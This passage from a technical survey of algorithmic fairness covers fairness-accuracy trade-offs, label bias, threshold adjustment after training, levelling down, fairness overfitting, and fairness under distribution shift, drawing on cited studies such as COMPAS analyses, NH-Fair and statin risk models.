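Subtracting one equation from the other gives x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means prediction is perfect. Requiring only approximate fairness doesn't avoid the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three demands can nearly hold only when the data nearly fit one of the two exceptions.

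This explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants. Its critics showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled high-risk, which is a failure of balance. Its defenders replied that the scores were calibrated. Both claims can be true, and the theorem does not establish which criterion matters more. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that calibrated scores can have equal false-positive rates or equal false-negative rates across groups, but not both.

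The theorem is about conflicts between fairness criteria, not accuracy. But ordinary training, which minimises average error, tends to produce calibrated scores, as Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. If base rates differ between groups, a penalty for violating equalised odds therefore works against that calibration.

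### What determines the size of the loss

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, relate the loss to how closely two predictions align. Let p(x) be the probability that a person with features x has a yes label, and q(x) the probability that this person belongs to the group that the model favours. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the groups are equally large, the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity is to accept a person when

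**p(x) > ½ + λ(q(x) − ½)**

Without the fairness term, the threshold is one half for everyone. The fairness term raises it for people whose features resemble those of the favoured group and lowers it for others. When the model knows each person's group, q(x) is either 1 or 0, so each group has a single threshold. At λ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 for the favoured group and 0.4 for the other.

How much accuracy falls depends on whose decisions change. Refusing someone whose probability of a positive label, p(x), is 0.55 raises the expected number of errors by 0.10, while refusing someone at 0.95 raises it by 0.90. Enforcing parity therefore lowers accuracy only slightly when it mostly changes doubtful cases, but lowers it a lot when the features that predict the label also predict the group, because confident predictions must then be overturned.

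A mediocre model can therefore lose less accuracy than a perfect one. The 10 per cent in the opening example is the minimum total error under parity, and a model that is already wrong for 20 per cent of people may reach parity by changing its least certain decisions, losing perhaps a point or two of accuracy.

In theory, adjusting thresholds and training with a fairness term can also produce the same classifier. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) derives group-specific thresholds as the optimal solution under several group fairness criteria. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of result to people who belong to several protected groups at once, and shows that weighting each person's errors suitably during training yields the same optimal classifier. Any practical advantage of one method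 over the other must then come from limited data, imperfect optimisation or restrictions on what information the model may use.

### If the recorded labels are wrong

These calculations assume the recorded labels are correct. Suppose that 60 people in each group deserve a yes, but whoever compiled the records wrongly marked 20 of group B's 60 as no. The records then show rates of 60 and 40 per cent, as in the opening example. A classifier that reproduces the records scores 100 per cent on them but is right about only 90 per cent of people. A classifier that accepts exactly the 60 deserving people in each group satisfies parity and is right about everybody, but scores only 90 per cent on the records because 20 of the labels are wrong.

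The parity constraint does not necessarily lead to that classifier. Accepting 40 people from each group also satisfies parity and scores 90 per cent on the records, but it can be right about only 80 per cent of people, which is worse than with no constraint. The argument therefore needs assumptions about how the labelling errors arose.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives one set of conditions under which ordinary training on biased data, with an equal-opportunity constraint, recovers the classifier that is best on the true labels. It is sufficient that the two groups have the same true rate of positive labels and are equally predictable, and that the bias is not too strong and affects only the disadvantaged group's positive examples, randomly removing them from the data or turning them into negatives.

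For example, suppose that 90 per cent of well-qualified people in either group deserve a yes, but the records wrongly list half of group B's positives as negatives. Only 45 per cent of B's well-qualified people now have a yes on record, so a model trained in the ordinary way refuses them all. Under equal opportunity, the model can't refuse them while accepting their counterparts in A. Refusing both would produce many errors on A's correct labels, so the model accepts both. This works because group B's remaining recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones. It could fail if the records had mislabelled a particular kind of person, such as everyone from one district.

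In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan tested the argument by adding controlled amounts of bias to data and scoring the models against unbiased labels. Under reasonable assumptions, the trade-off disappeared, and fairness and accuracy sometimes improved together. They criticise researchers who cite biased labels as a reason for fairness methods and then measure accuracy on the same kind of labels.

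Outside such simulations, the true labels are usually missing. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses an exception, a dataset of 856 students that contains both people's guesses about how each student would do at school and the actual results. Researchers can train a model on the guesses and evaluate it on the results, although Defrance and colleagues note that the results probably contain some bias too. Such datasets are rare and often small.

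The label-bias argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a measured loss of accuracy, but it does not show that constraints will help in general. It is most convincing when people know how the records became wrong, and they may then be able to fix the error more directly than with constraints. Pfohl and colleagues recommend studying the source of the error and looking for an outcome measure without it.

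### Adjusting thresholds after training

The simplest way to equalise error rates leaves training alone:

1. Train an ordinary model that gives every person a score.
2. On held-out data, record each group's true and false positive rates at every possible threshold.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that total error is as low as possible while the groups' rates stay within a tolerance r of each other.

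Exact equality may require some random decisions, as in the coin-tossing example. A small tolerance can make them unnecessary.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that researchers had underrated threshold adjustment because of two faults in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons required exact equality between groups from threshold adjustment but allowed other methods some slack, and they used models of different quality for different methods. To correct the second fault, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained for fairness and reset its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone. This "unprocessing" shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so methods can be compared from the same starting point.

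Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census data, such as income and employment, with four racial groups. On each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The fairness methods included the exponentiated-gradient reduction described earlier. They then took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to every level of equalised odds. On all five tasks it matched or beat the other models at every level, within 95 per cent confidence intervals. They found no exceptions across the whole study, which covered 11,000 models and six datasets.

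On three of the five tasks, though, a fairness method produced the model with the most accurate scores, possibly because some fairness methods use far more computation. The exponentiated-gradient method took about ten times as long to train as the gradient-boosted decision trees it was built on. The study therefore shows that developers can search for accurate scores and choose thresholds separately, but it does not show that fairness methods never produce better scores.

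This separation also divides a loss of accuracy into two parts. Suppose the best model is 82 per cent accurate, and adjusting its thresholds to meet a fairness tolerance of 0.05 lowers its accuracy to 80.5 per cent. A model trained with a fairness penalty meets the same tolerance at 78 per cent. Of the four points lost, 1.5 come from the constraint, given these labels and features, and 2.5 come from the training method.

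A poor method of enforcing fairness can remove nearly all of a model's accuracy advantage over giving everyone the same prediction. On the Adult dataset, the penalty of Kamishima and colleagues almost closed the parity gap but left the model barely more accurate than one that predicts low income for everyone, which is right for about 76 per cent of people and satisfies parity exactly.

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, where ordinary methods probably come close to the best possible scores, and left images and text to future work. Adjusting thresholds is not optimal in some theoretical counterexamples. Group thresholds also require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which the law or the available data may rule out.

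Practical experience supports adjusting each group's cut-off after training, where this is possible. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this on programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. They set the cut-offs so that each programme selected a similar share of the people in need from each group, and measured accuracy as the share of selected people who truly had the need. Disparities shrank substantially with a negligible loss of accuracy, as one would expect if the adjustment mostly swaps people whose scores are close to the cut-off.

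*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared fairness methods on artificial records generated with added noise to protect privacy. Adjustments after training again gave the steadier trade-offs. The exponentiated-gradient reduction preserved performance but reduced disparities less.

### Fairness penalties in a medical model

Equalising error rates across groups is a questionable goal when a decision's benefit depends directly on risk. Pfohl and colleagues studied models that predict a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease. Doctors use these predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. If the scores are calibrated and treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 7.5 per cent, that is the best threshold for every group. Groups with more disease will have higher true and false positive rates at that threshold. Equalising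 those rates means treating some patients for whom the drug does more harm than good, or withholding it from others who would benefit.

To measure what a model is worth to patients, they use net benefit, whose standard form at a threshold t is

**net benefit = true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)**

with both counts expressed as shares of all patients. At a threshold of 7.5 per cent, about 12 needless treatments cancel out one correct one. At 20 per cent, four do. The study used a variant that assumes statins reduce every patient's risk by 27.5 per cent.

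The data came from American insurance claims for patients aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease or statin use. One experiment compared ordinary training on all patients with methods that penalised performance differences between groups or tried to improve results for the worst-served group. Ordinary training usually gave every group its highest AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who falls ill above one who does not. Some alternatives were better calibrated for some groups, but after the researchers corrected every model's threshold for calibration errors, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

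Another experiment penalised violations of equalised odds, with penalty weights from 0.01 to 10. As the weight rose, the differences in error rates between groups shrank towards zero and AUC fell for every group. Small weights slightly improved calibration and did little or no harm to net benefit. Large weights pushed everyone's estimated risk towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Net benefit then fell clearly in every group. Most of this loss came from poor calibration, so changing the thresholds recovered much of it. But with the new thresholds, the differences in error rates were about as large as, or larger than, those of the model trained without the penalty.

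Pfohl and colleagues recommend building calibrated models that predict well for every group, then choosing thresholds according to the benefits and harms of treatment. Of the 74 papers that Roth and colleagues surveyed, theirs was the only one with a concrete recommendation on how to use a specification during development to improve the system overall. The advice depends on three assumptions: that recorded outcomes are equally accurate for every group, that treatment is equally worthwhile for patients with equal risk, and that there is enough capacity to treat everyone above the threshold. Where those assumptions hold, the case against a strong equalised-odds penalty is persuasive.

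### Comparing with well-tuned ordinary training

A fairness method can also look better than it is if its authors tuned it more carefully than the ordinary model they compared it with. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* with NH-Fair, which compares 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. They searched for the best settings for every method on every dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs. For ordinary training, they kept the model whose accuracies on the two groups were closest to the highest that any ordinary model had reached on each group.

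Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat this baseline. The choice of optimiser, its learning rate and the use of pretrained weights affected both accuracy and fairness, while batch size and model depth mattered less. Researchers who fix these settings in advance may therefore credit a fairness method with an improvement that better tuning would have produced anyway. *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from 5,940 training runs, mostly on tabular data. Routine steps such as selecting and rescaling features often balanced fairness with performance, although the effect varied between datasets.

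The table shows averages over five runs on two of the NH-Fair datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise wavy hair in men and women. HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions, and the task is to detect malignant ones in younger and older patients. The figures are accuracies for CelebA and AUCs for HAM10000, all multiplied by 100. A higher equalised-odds score means a fairer model.

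| Dataset and method | Average | Worse-served group | Gap between groups | Equalised-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary training | 86.57 | 83.76 | 6.76 | 81.91 |
| CelebA, random augmentation | 86.72 | 83.89 | 6.80 | 81.73 |
| CelebA, gap penalty | 85.62 | 83.17 | 5.90 | 93.94 |
| HAM10000, ordinary training | 88.35 | 84.67 | 4.11 | 86.79 |
| HAM10000, random augmentation | 89.09 | 84.67 | 4.99 | 88.43 |
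| HAM10000, gap penalty | 84.97 | 82.57 | 3.07 | 98.15 |

The gap penalty, a direct fairness term in the loss, considerably improves equalised odds on both datasets, as intended. However, it lowers performance both on average and for the worse-served group.

Random augmentation trains a model on randomly altered copies of the images, with no fairness term. It raised average performance on all seven datasets without harming either the better-served or the worse-served group. Tan and colleagues say that it consistently delivers gains in parity, which is too generous, since the gap between groups grew on five of the seven. A developer who looked only at the gap would have missed that the method helped without harming either group.

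Larger models did not reliably narrow the gaps either. Tan and colleagues also tested general models that take both images and text. Averaged over several datasets, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 (2024) was 1.5 points more accurate than the 11-billion version, but its gap between groups was a point wider. With Gemma 3 (2025), the gap shrank from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 3.2 in the largest.

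### Levelling down

The gap penalty narrowed the accuracy difference on CelebA but lowered accuracy for both groups, from about 90.5 to 89.1 per cent for the better-served group and from 83.8 to 83.2 for the other. Levelling down means reaching equality by making results worse for the better-served group and better for nobody. Most fairness formulas permit it because they measure only differences between groups. For example, a model that ignores its input and decides by coin toss satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds.

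Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many of the fairness methods they tested on image classifiers lowered performance for all groups, with the largest losses in the groups that had been served best. The advantaged groups' losses therefore did not bring gains for the disadvantaged ones. Of the methods tested, only their own, which adapts data augmentation to the groups, improved results for disadvantaged groups.

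The NH-Fair results from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted. Tan and colleagues compared each selected model with the tuned baseline on test data. Of the 90 combinations of method and dataset, 39 left both groups worse off and 29 left both better off. Only nine showed the usual trade-off, in which the disadvantaged group gains and the advantaged group loses. In the remaining 13, the gap widened and the advantaged group benefited. The gap penalty left both groups worse off on five of the seven datasets and both better off on none. These counts ignore the size of the changes, some of which were small, but the models were selected by a procedure designed to avoid harm where possible.

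In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to the goal behind these formulas. They argue that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, without defending it. Strict egalitarianism treats equality as good in itself, whatever happens to the people concerned. In cancer screening, for example, missing more tumours in one group does not help another group whose tumours the model already misses. They accept that such levelling down might sometimes be justified, but find that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

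Their alternative is to set a minimum level of performance for every group, such as finding at least 80 per cent of cancers. If the model falls short for one group, a developer has to improve the model for that group, change its threshold or collect better data, because making the model worse for the better-served group does not help. A minimum still allows unequal results above it, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks the inequality itself is the harm.

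### When a loss is worth accepting

The objection to levelling down does not apply when somebody gains. If a programme has a fixed number of places, a place that one group loses can go to another, which may justify a small fall in overall accuracy. Average accuracy isn't a neutral standard, since it weights large groups more heavily than small ones and treats every error as equally bad.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) develops this argument for medicine. It proposes measuring a model's net benefit separately in each group and trying to raise the lowest figure. With enough capacity, this need not conflict with helping patients overall, because developers can use whichever model works best for each group. A conflict arises when a clinic cannot treat everyone above the clinically best threshold. Suppose that threshold is 7.5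 per cent, but the clinic has room only for patients whose risk is above 12 per cent. It could lower the cut-off to 9 per cent for the worst-served group and raise it slightly for everyone else. The worst-served group would benefit more, but total benefit would fall. Plotting total benefit against the lowest group's benefit shows how much total benefit the clinic would give up with each choice of thresholds.

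This defence covers only the accuracy loss needed for the improvement. Developers can check how much is needed by reporting each group's results beside those of a well-tuned ordinary model with adjusted thresholds. If that model gives the worst-served group the same benefit with fewer errors elsewhere, the extra errors come from the fairness method and benefit nobody.

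## Does fairness reached in training hold on new data?

Fairness reached in training often holds only partly on new data. A model can meet a fairness limit on its training data and exceed it on new people from the same population, just as it can fit its training labels and still make mistakes later. Researchers call this fairness overfitting. The risk is highest when a model memorises its training data and when a group has few members.

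### Why the fairness term can stop working

A large neural network can fit every training label, and a classifier that makes no errors satisfies equalised odds. The gap in error rates between groups is then zero on the training data, so a penalty on that gap no longer affects training, whatever its weight. On new data the network still makes mistakes, and may make more of them for one group.

With demographic parity, by contrast, a network that fits every training label still has a gap if the groups' rates of positive labels differ, so the penalty continues to affect training. But a network with enough parameters can close the gap on the training data by changing its predictions for particular people in it, which doesn't reduce the gap on new data.

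In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a DenseNet-121 network to find five conditions in chest X-rays. For one of them, consolidation, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.996 for both sexes on the training images, which left no gap to penalise. On the test images, the AUC was 0.896 for men and 0.808 for women. Averaged over the five conditions, the test gap between the sexes was 0.047 with ordinary training, 0.087 with an equalised-odds penalty and 0.076 with a parity penalty. Only a penalty on the difference in loss reduced the gap, to 0.028.

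The penalties seem to have made little difference to fairness. On roughly 45,000 validation images, the average gap was 0.007 without a penalty and between 0.005 and 0.011 with one. The paper concludes that such penalties can make a model less fair, but its test set has only 234 images, too few to measure these gaps well.

Their face-recognition experiment is stronger evidence. A ResNet-152 network recognised men more accurately than women, so the researchers trained a version that had to separate women's faces by a wider margin. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training set, it grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points, mostly because accuracy for women fell from 90.7 to 85.7 per cent.

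However, fairness terms sometimes work in large networks. The gap penalty that Tan and colleagues tuned improved equalised odds on test images.

### Why small groups give noisy gaps

Even without memorisation, a measured fairness gap is uncertain, because each group's rate is an estimate from a limited number of people. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a paper on diagnosing strokes, applies a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality to each group:

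**P(|R̂_g − R_g| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2 · n_g · t²)**

R_g is the model's true error rate for group g, R̂_g is the rate measured on n_g people, and t is any margin of error. At 95 per cent confidence, the measured rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 10,000 people, 14 points with 100 and 25 points with 30. These are worst-case limits, but typical errors in small samples are also large. If a model selects exactly half of each of two groups in the population, the selection rates in samples of 30 people per group will differ by about 10 points on average.

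The inequality also assumes that the data did not influence the model. Training breaks this assumption because it uses the data to search for a model with a small measured gap, and that gap may be small only by luck.

A handful of people in the test set can reverse the apparent effect of a fairness method. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adjusted the thresholds of finished models to achieve demographic parity, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the gap seemed to grow from 0.545 to 0.714, but the test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Among groups with at least 30 people, the same adjustment cut the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. Excluding small groups makes the figure more reliable but leaves the model's treatment of those groups unchecked.

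Developers can also exploit the noise, on purpose or by accident. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data to select men and women at equal rates, using ten random divisions into training and test data. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But in its best division, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender who reported only that division could make logistic regression look like the fairest model.

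### Measuring fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define the fairness generalisation error as

**average gap on new data − average gap on the training data**

For demographic parity, the gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. The error compares the average gap on the training set with the average gap on a new dataset of the same size, with both averages taken over many possible training sets. It measures overfitting rather than unfairness, because if the training data had no influence on the model, the error would be zero however unfair the model was.

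Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, using gender to define the groups. They compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties on training sets of different sizes. All four methods overfitted, especially with little data. Some penalties slightly reduced the generalisation error, while others increased it, sometimes to twice that of ordinary training.

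A model can be fairer even when its generalisation error doubles. Suppose ordinary training gives a gap of 0.10 on the training data and 0.12 on new data, while training with a penalty gives 0.01 and 0.05. The generalisation error has doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, but the penalised model is still much fairer on new data. The doubling shows that a developer who looks only at the training gap will overestimate how much the penalty reduced the gap on new data.

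Their theory gives an upper limit on the error. In its simplest form, with group sizes n₀ and n₁ treated as fixed and n people in total, the limit is

**√[ (n/2) · (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² · I(W; V) ]**

I(W; V) is the mutual information between the model's parameters W and the training data's features and group labels V. It measures memorisation, and is zero if the parameters contain no information about that data. The middle factor measures how small and unbalanced the groups are. With 1,000 people split equally between two groups, the limit is about 0.09 times the square root of I(W; V). A split of 950 to 50 makes the limit five times as large, at about 0.45 times that square root.

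Demographic parity ignores the true labels, so they do not appear in the limit. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest of the four subgroups formed by group and label. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that parity carries over to new data if the model's dependence on its training data grows more slowly than the number of examples and neither group's share shrinks towards zero. Both results give sufficient conditions, so a model that does not meet them may still be fair on new data.

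The theory also suggested a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS examples, this cut the parity gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for a penalty on the difference in average predictions, and from 0.098 to 0.008 for a penalty on statistical dependence. For Kamishima and colleagues' penalty, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. It is unclear from these figures whether the models overfit less or the penalties worked better during training.

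### Enforcing the limit on separate data

Developers commonly choose settings such as the learning rate on validation data, which they keep separate from the data used to fit the model. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, choose the weights on fairness limits in the same way. They adapt the game from *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, in which one player adjusts the model and the other raises the weights on the limits the model breaks. In the new version, the first player uses only a training set, and the second counts violations only on a separate validation set.

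The validation data can influence the model only through the weights, of which there are only about as many as there are limits. Suppose the training set is fixed and the weights can take only the values on a finite grid. Each point on the grid then leads to one model, so there is a finite list of candidates, which nobody needed the validation data to produce. Choosing from a short list leaves little room for overfitting, even if each candidate has millions of parameters. With high probability, every candidate's average violation on the validation data differs from its true average by less than

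**B · √[ (m · ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n) ]**

m is the number of limits, n is the number of validation examples, ε sets how fine the grid is, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. B is the range of values that one example can contribute to a violation, and B′ is the largest size of any loss. The formula does not include the number of model parameters. With two limits, 10,000 validation examples, B = B′ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is about 0.026.

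The guarantee covers only the difference between the violation on validation data and the violation in the population. If no available model comes close to meeting the limits, both violations will be large. The guarantee on task loss still depends on the model's complexity. Small groups also remain a problem, because B grows as a group shrinks. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, each member can count 100 times as much in the group's rate as in the overall rate.

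The proofs also require an idealised optimiser or strongly convex losses, so Cotter and colleagues tested simpler versions that have no guarantee. In a simulation, models had to tell apart two overlapping clusters of points while finding at least 97 per cent of the positive cases. Enforcing this minimum on separate data brought the models closer to meeting it on test data but made them slightly less accurate. The benefit was largest for a network with 100 hidden units and smallest for a linear model.

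They then used four real datasets, with 100 random splits of each. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions on test data, followed by the largest violation of any limit. A negative violation means that the model met every limit. Both constrained methods had the same total amount of data.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Limits enforced on the training data | Limits enforced on separate data |
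|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | 14.2%, 0.300 | 17.3%, 0.022 | 19.9%, −0.008 |
| Business records, lattice | 15.6%, 0.278 | 22.2%, 0.073 | 22.1%, 0.072 |
| Adult, neural network | 15.6%, 0.075 | 15.6%, 0.011 | 16.9%, 0.005 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 35.3%, 0.046 | 35.3%, 0.038 | 37.8%, 0.004 |

On COMPAS, when the same data was used for both purposes, the network met its limits in training with 0.005 to spare but broke one by 0.038 on test data, hardly better than ordinary training. With separate data the violation almost disappeared, but the error rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. Part of this increase probably comes from fitting the model to half as many examples. On the business records, where the task was to recognise two descriptions of the same firm, separate data made no difference. Cotter and colleagues chose larger networks than the tasks needed so that overfitting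 would appear, and a smaller network might benefit less from separate data.

Narla (2026) found a similar effect when setting thresholds after training. On health care survey data, a random forest had learned its training records almost perfectly, and thresholds chosen on those records raised its parity gap from 0.089 to 0.253. When Narla set aside a quarter of the training data for choosing thresholds, the gap fell from 0.086 to 0.037. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorised less, choosing thresholds on the training records reduced the gap more than choosing them on held-out data did.

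Using held-out data in training can still fail to improve fairness on new data if the held-out data influences too many of the model's parameters. Cherepanova and colleagues also trained their X-ray network on fairness penalties computed from held-out images. None of the three penalties reduced the average gap, either on the held-out images or on the small test set. They suggest that the network overfitted the held-out penalty too. The penalty could affect every parameter in their network, whereas the held-out data in the two-dataset game determines only a few weights. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes applying the fairness term only to a network's last layer, which also leaves fewer parameters that can overfit to that term.

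### Larger margins for smaller groups

Deng and colleagues designed FIFA in 2022 for networks that already classify their training data correctly. They found that equalised odds changed over ten times as much as classification error between training and test data in ResNet-10 networks trained on CelebA. FIFA uses the margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the highest other score. A training example with a small margin is close to the decision boundary, so similar new examples may fall on the wrong side. Small groups need larger margins because their few training examples are a less reliable guide to where new members will fall.

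FIFA therefore subtracts an amount Δ from the correct class's score during training:

**Δ = C / ñ^(1/4) + δ**

C is a setting that the developer tunes, and ñ is the number of training examples with that label, adjusted for the sizes of the groups within it. δ is zero for the largest group with that label and can be positive for smaller ones. For example, if the correct class scores 2.0, the other class scores 1.5 and Δ is 0.8, the training loss lowers the correct score to 1.2, so the example counts as an error and the network keeps learning from it. After training, the model uses its normal scores and does not need anyone's group membership.

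Deng and colleagues combined FIFA with the grid-search version of the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise blond hair in men and women, with a fairness tolerance of 0.01. Without FIFA, the equalised-odds violation was 6.7 per cent on the training data and 20.3 per cent on the test data. With FIFA, the figures were 5.3 and 2.8 per cent. FIFA also reduced the test violation of a logistic regression on the Adult data from 6.7 to 2.8 per cent, but hardly changed the result on a Dutch census dataset.

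The main table gives the fairness violation and the average of that violation and the balanced error, which weights each class equally. These figures imply that the balanced error on CelebA rose from 7.7 to 10.7 per cent as fairness improved. The comparison also favours FIFA, because it had more settings to tune and the researchers chose each method's best run by its score on the test set. They repeated the chosen runs 20 times, which reduces the effect of luck in random initialisation but not in choosing settings on the test set.

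### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does not penalise differences at all. It chooses the parameters θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

**minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)**

During training, the method gives more weight to groups with high loss. Levelling down, or making the better-served group worse, cannot improve this objective. But if a network fits all its training examples, the loss is near zero for every group, including the worst-off one, and so provides little signal for further training.

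In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that group DRO did little for large networks under usual training settings, because the networks' poor results for some groups appeared only on new data. When the researchers added strong regularisation, through either a heavier penalty on large parameters or early stopping, accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy remained high. Regularisation stops the network from fitting every example, so the groups' training losses still differ and group DRO can act on the difference.

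Cherepanova and colleagues tried the same kind of objective in 2021 without making strong regularisation part of the method. In face recognition, the training losses for men and women became similar, but the accuracy gap on new data narrowed only slightly. In the X-ray task, they report no improvement in fairness, since the average test gap rose from 0.047 to 0.049. But average AUC also rose, from 0.816 to 0.840 for men and from 0.781 to 0.840 for women. The test set is small, but a model may improve for both sexes even when the gap between them does not narrow.

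### When the population changes

All these remedies assume that new people come from the same distribution as the training data. If a model is used in another place or year, its fairness can change even if it did not overfit. For example, suppose a model accepts everyone with a degree and no one else. In one state, 40 per cent of each group have a degree, so the model satisfies demographic parity exactly. In another, 40 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other have one, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by 15 percentage points.

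In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding and colleagues built prediction tasks from US census surveys covering different states and years, to replace the old Adult dataset. They found that the effect of a fairness method varied greatly between states. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall unpredictably.

In a small example, Black and colleagues trained four models on data from California to predict income while reducing the parity gap, then applied them to data from Tennessee.

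| Model | Gap in California | Gap in Tennessee | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7.8 | 10.2 | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 3.5 | 9.7 | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| Random forest | 8.8 | 12.7 | 80.3% | 77.1% |
| Support vector machine | 3.3 | 11.5 | 78.5% | 76.3% |

Every fairness gap widened, and the fairest model in California ranked third in Tennessee. Accuracy was a poor indicator of the wider gaps. In a similar test on mortgage data, when a logistic regression was moved from Suffolk County to a more rural part of the Boston area, its accuracy rose from 81.9 to 91.8 per cent while its fairness gap grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The comparison has no models trained without a fairness method, so these methods may still have helped in the new places.

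A classifier's fairness can change a lot without an obvious change in the data. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) took a classifier with a parity gap of at most 0.02 on COMPAS and gave some people in the data more weight than others. The distribution of each feature looked almost the same, but the gap rose to at least 0.2. The researchers searched for weights that would do this, so the result is a worst case rather than a forecast. They also trained models to stay fair under every such reweighting. These models stayed fairer as the weights changed, but their accuracy on the original test data fell by up to 5 to 10 per cent.

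Schrouff and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, used statistical tests to find out what had changed between datasets in dermatology and in health records. Several things had often changed together, such as the mix of patients, how common the disease was and how it appeared in the data. A method that corrects for only one of these changes can fail, which makes a general remedy hard to find.

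In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues studied models that read X-rays and other medical images. Such models can use signs of a patient's age, sex or race as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Correcting for these shortcuts closed fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the models that were best on that data were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models whose internal features carried less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings. A hospital that adopts a model therefore needs to measure the model's fairness on its own patients.

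### Do other fairness metrics improve too?

Improving one fairness metric may not improve another, even on the same data, as when parity and equal opportunity conflicted on Adult. Likewise, narrowing the gap for one demographic attribute may not narrow it for another. When Cherepanova and colleagues penalised the difference in loss between men and women, the sex gap for consolidation fell from 0.088 to 0.016 on the small X-ray test set, but differences between age groups grew. Their face-recognition network with wider margins for women also did worse on all four racial groups in another dataset, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened from 4.5 to 6.5 points.

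Hiding people's group from a network does not guarantee equal accuracy. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a face-recognition system until an adversary could no longer distinguish men from women by the system's features. When they did this by altering the features of women's faces, the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 4.6 to 8.4 points. When they altered the features of men's faces instead, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more for men (from 94.1 to 87.7 per cent) than for women (from 89.5 to 85.9 per cent).

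One measure of demographic parity can improve while another worsens. In Narla's study of agricultural business loans, a model at first predicted default for partnerships 0.65 times as often as for corporations. Adjusting the thresholds brought this ratio to 1.04, close to parity, but the largest difference in predicted default rates between any two types of business rose from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The adjusted model predicted default for 16 to 19 per cent of each type, up from about 2 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the loans in the data had defaulted. Some of the increase in predicted defaults came from choosing thresholds to balance accuracy between defaulting and repaid loans, and the study did not separate that effect from the effect of the fairness constraint.

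## What does training for robustness cost, and which disturbances does it cover?

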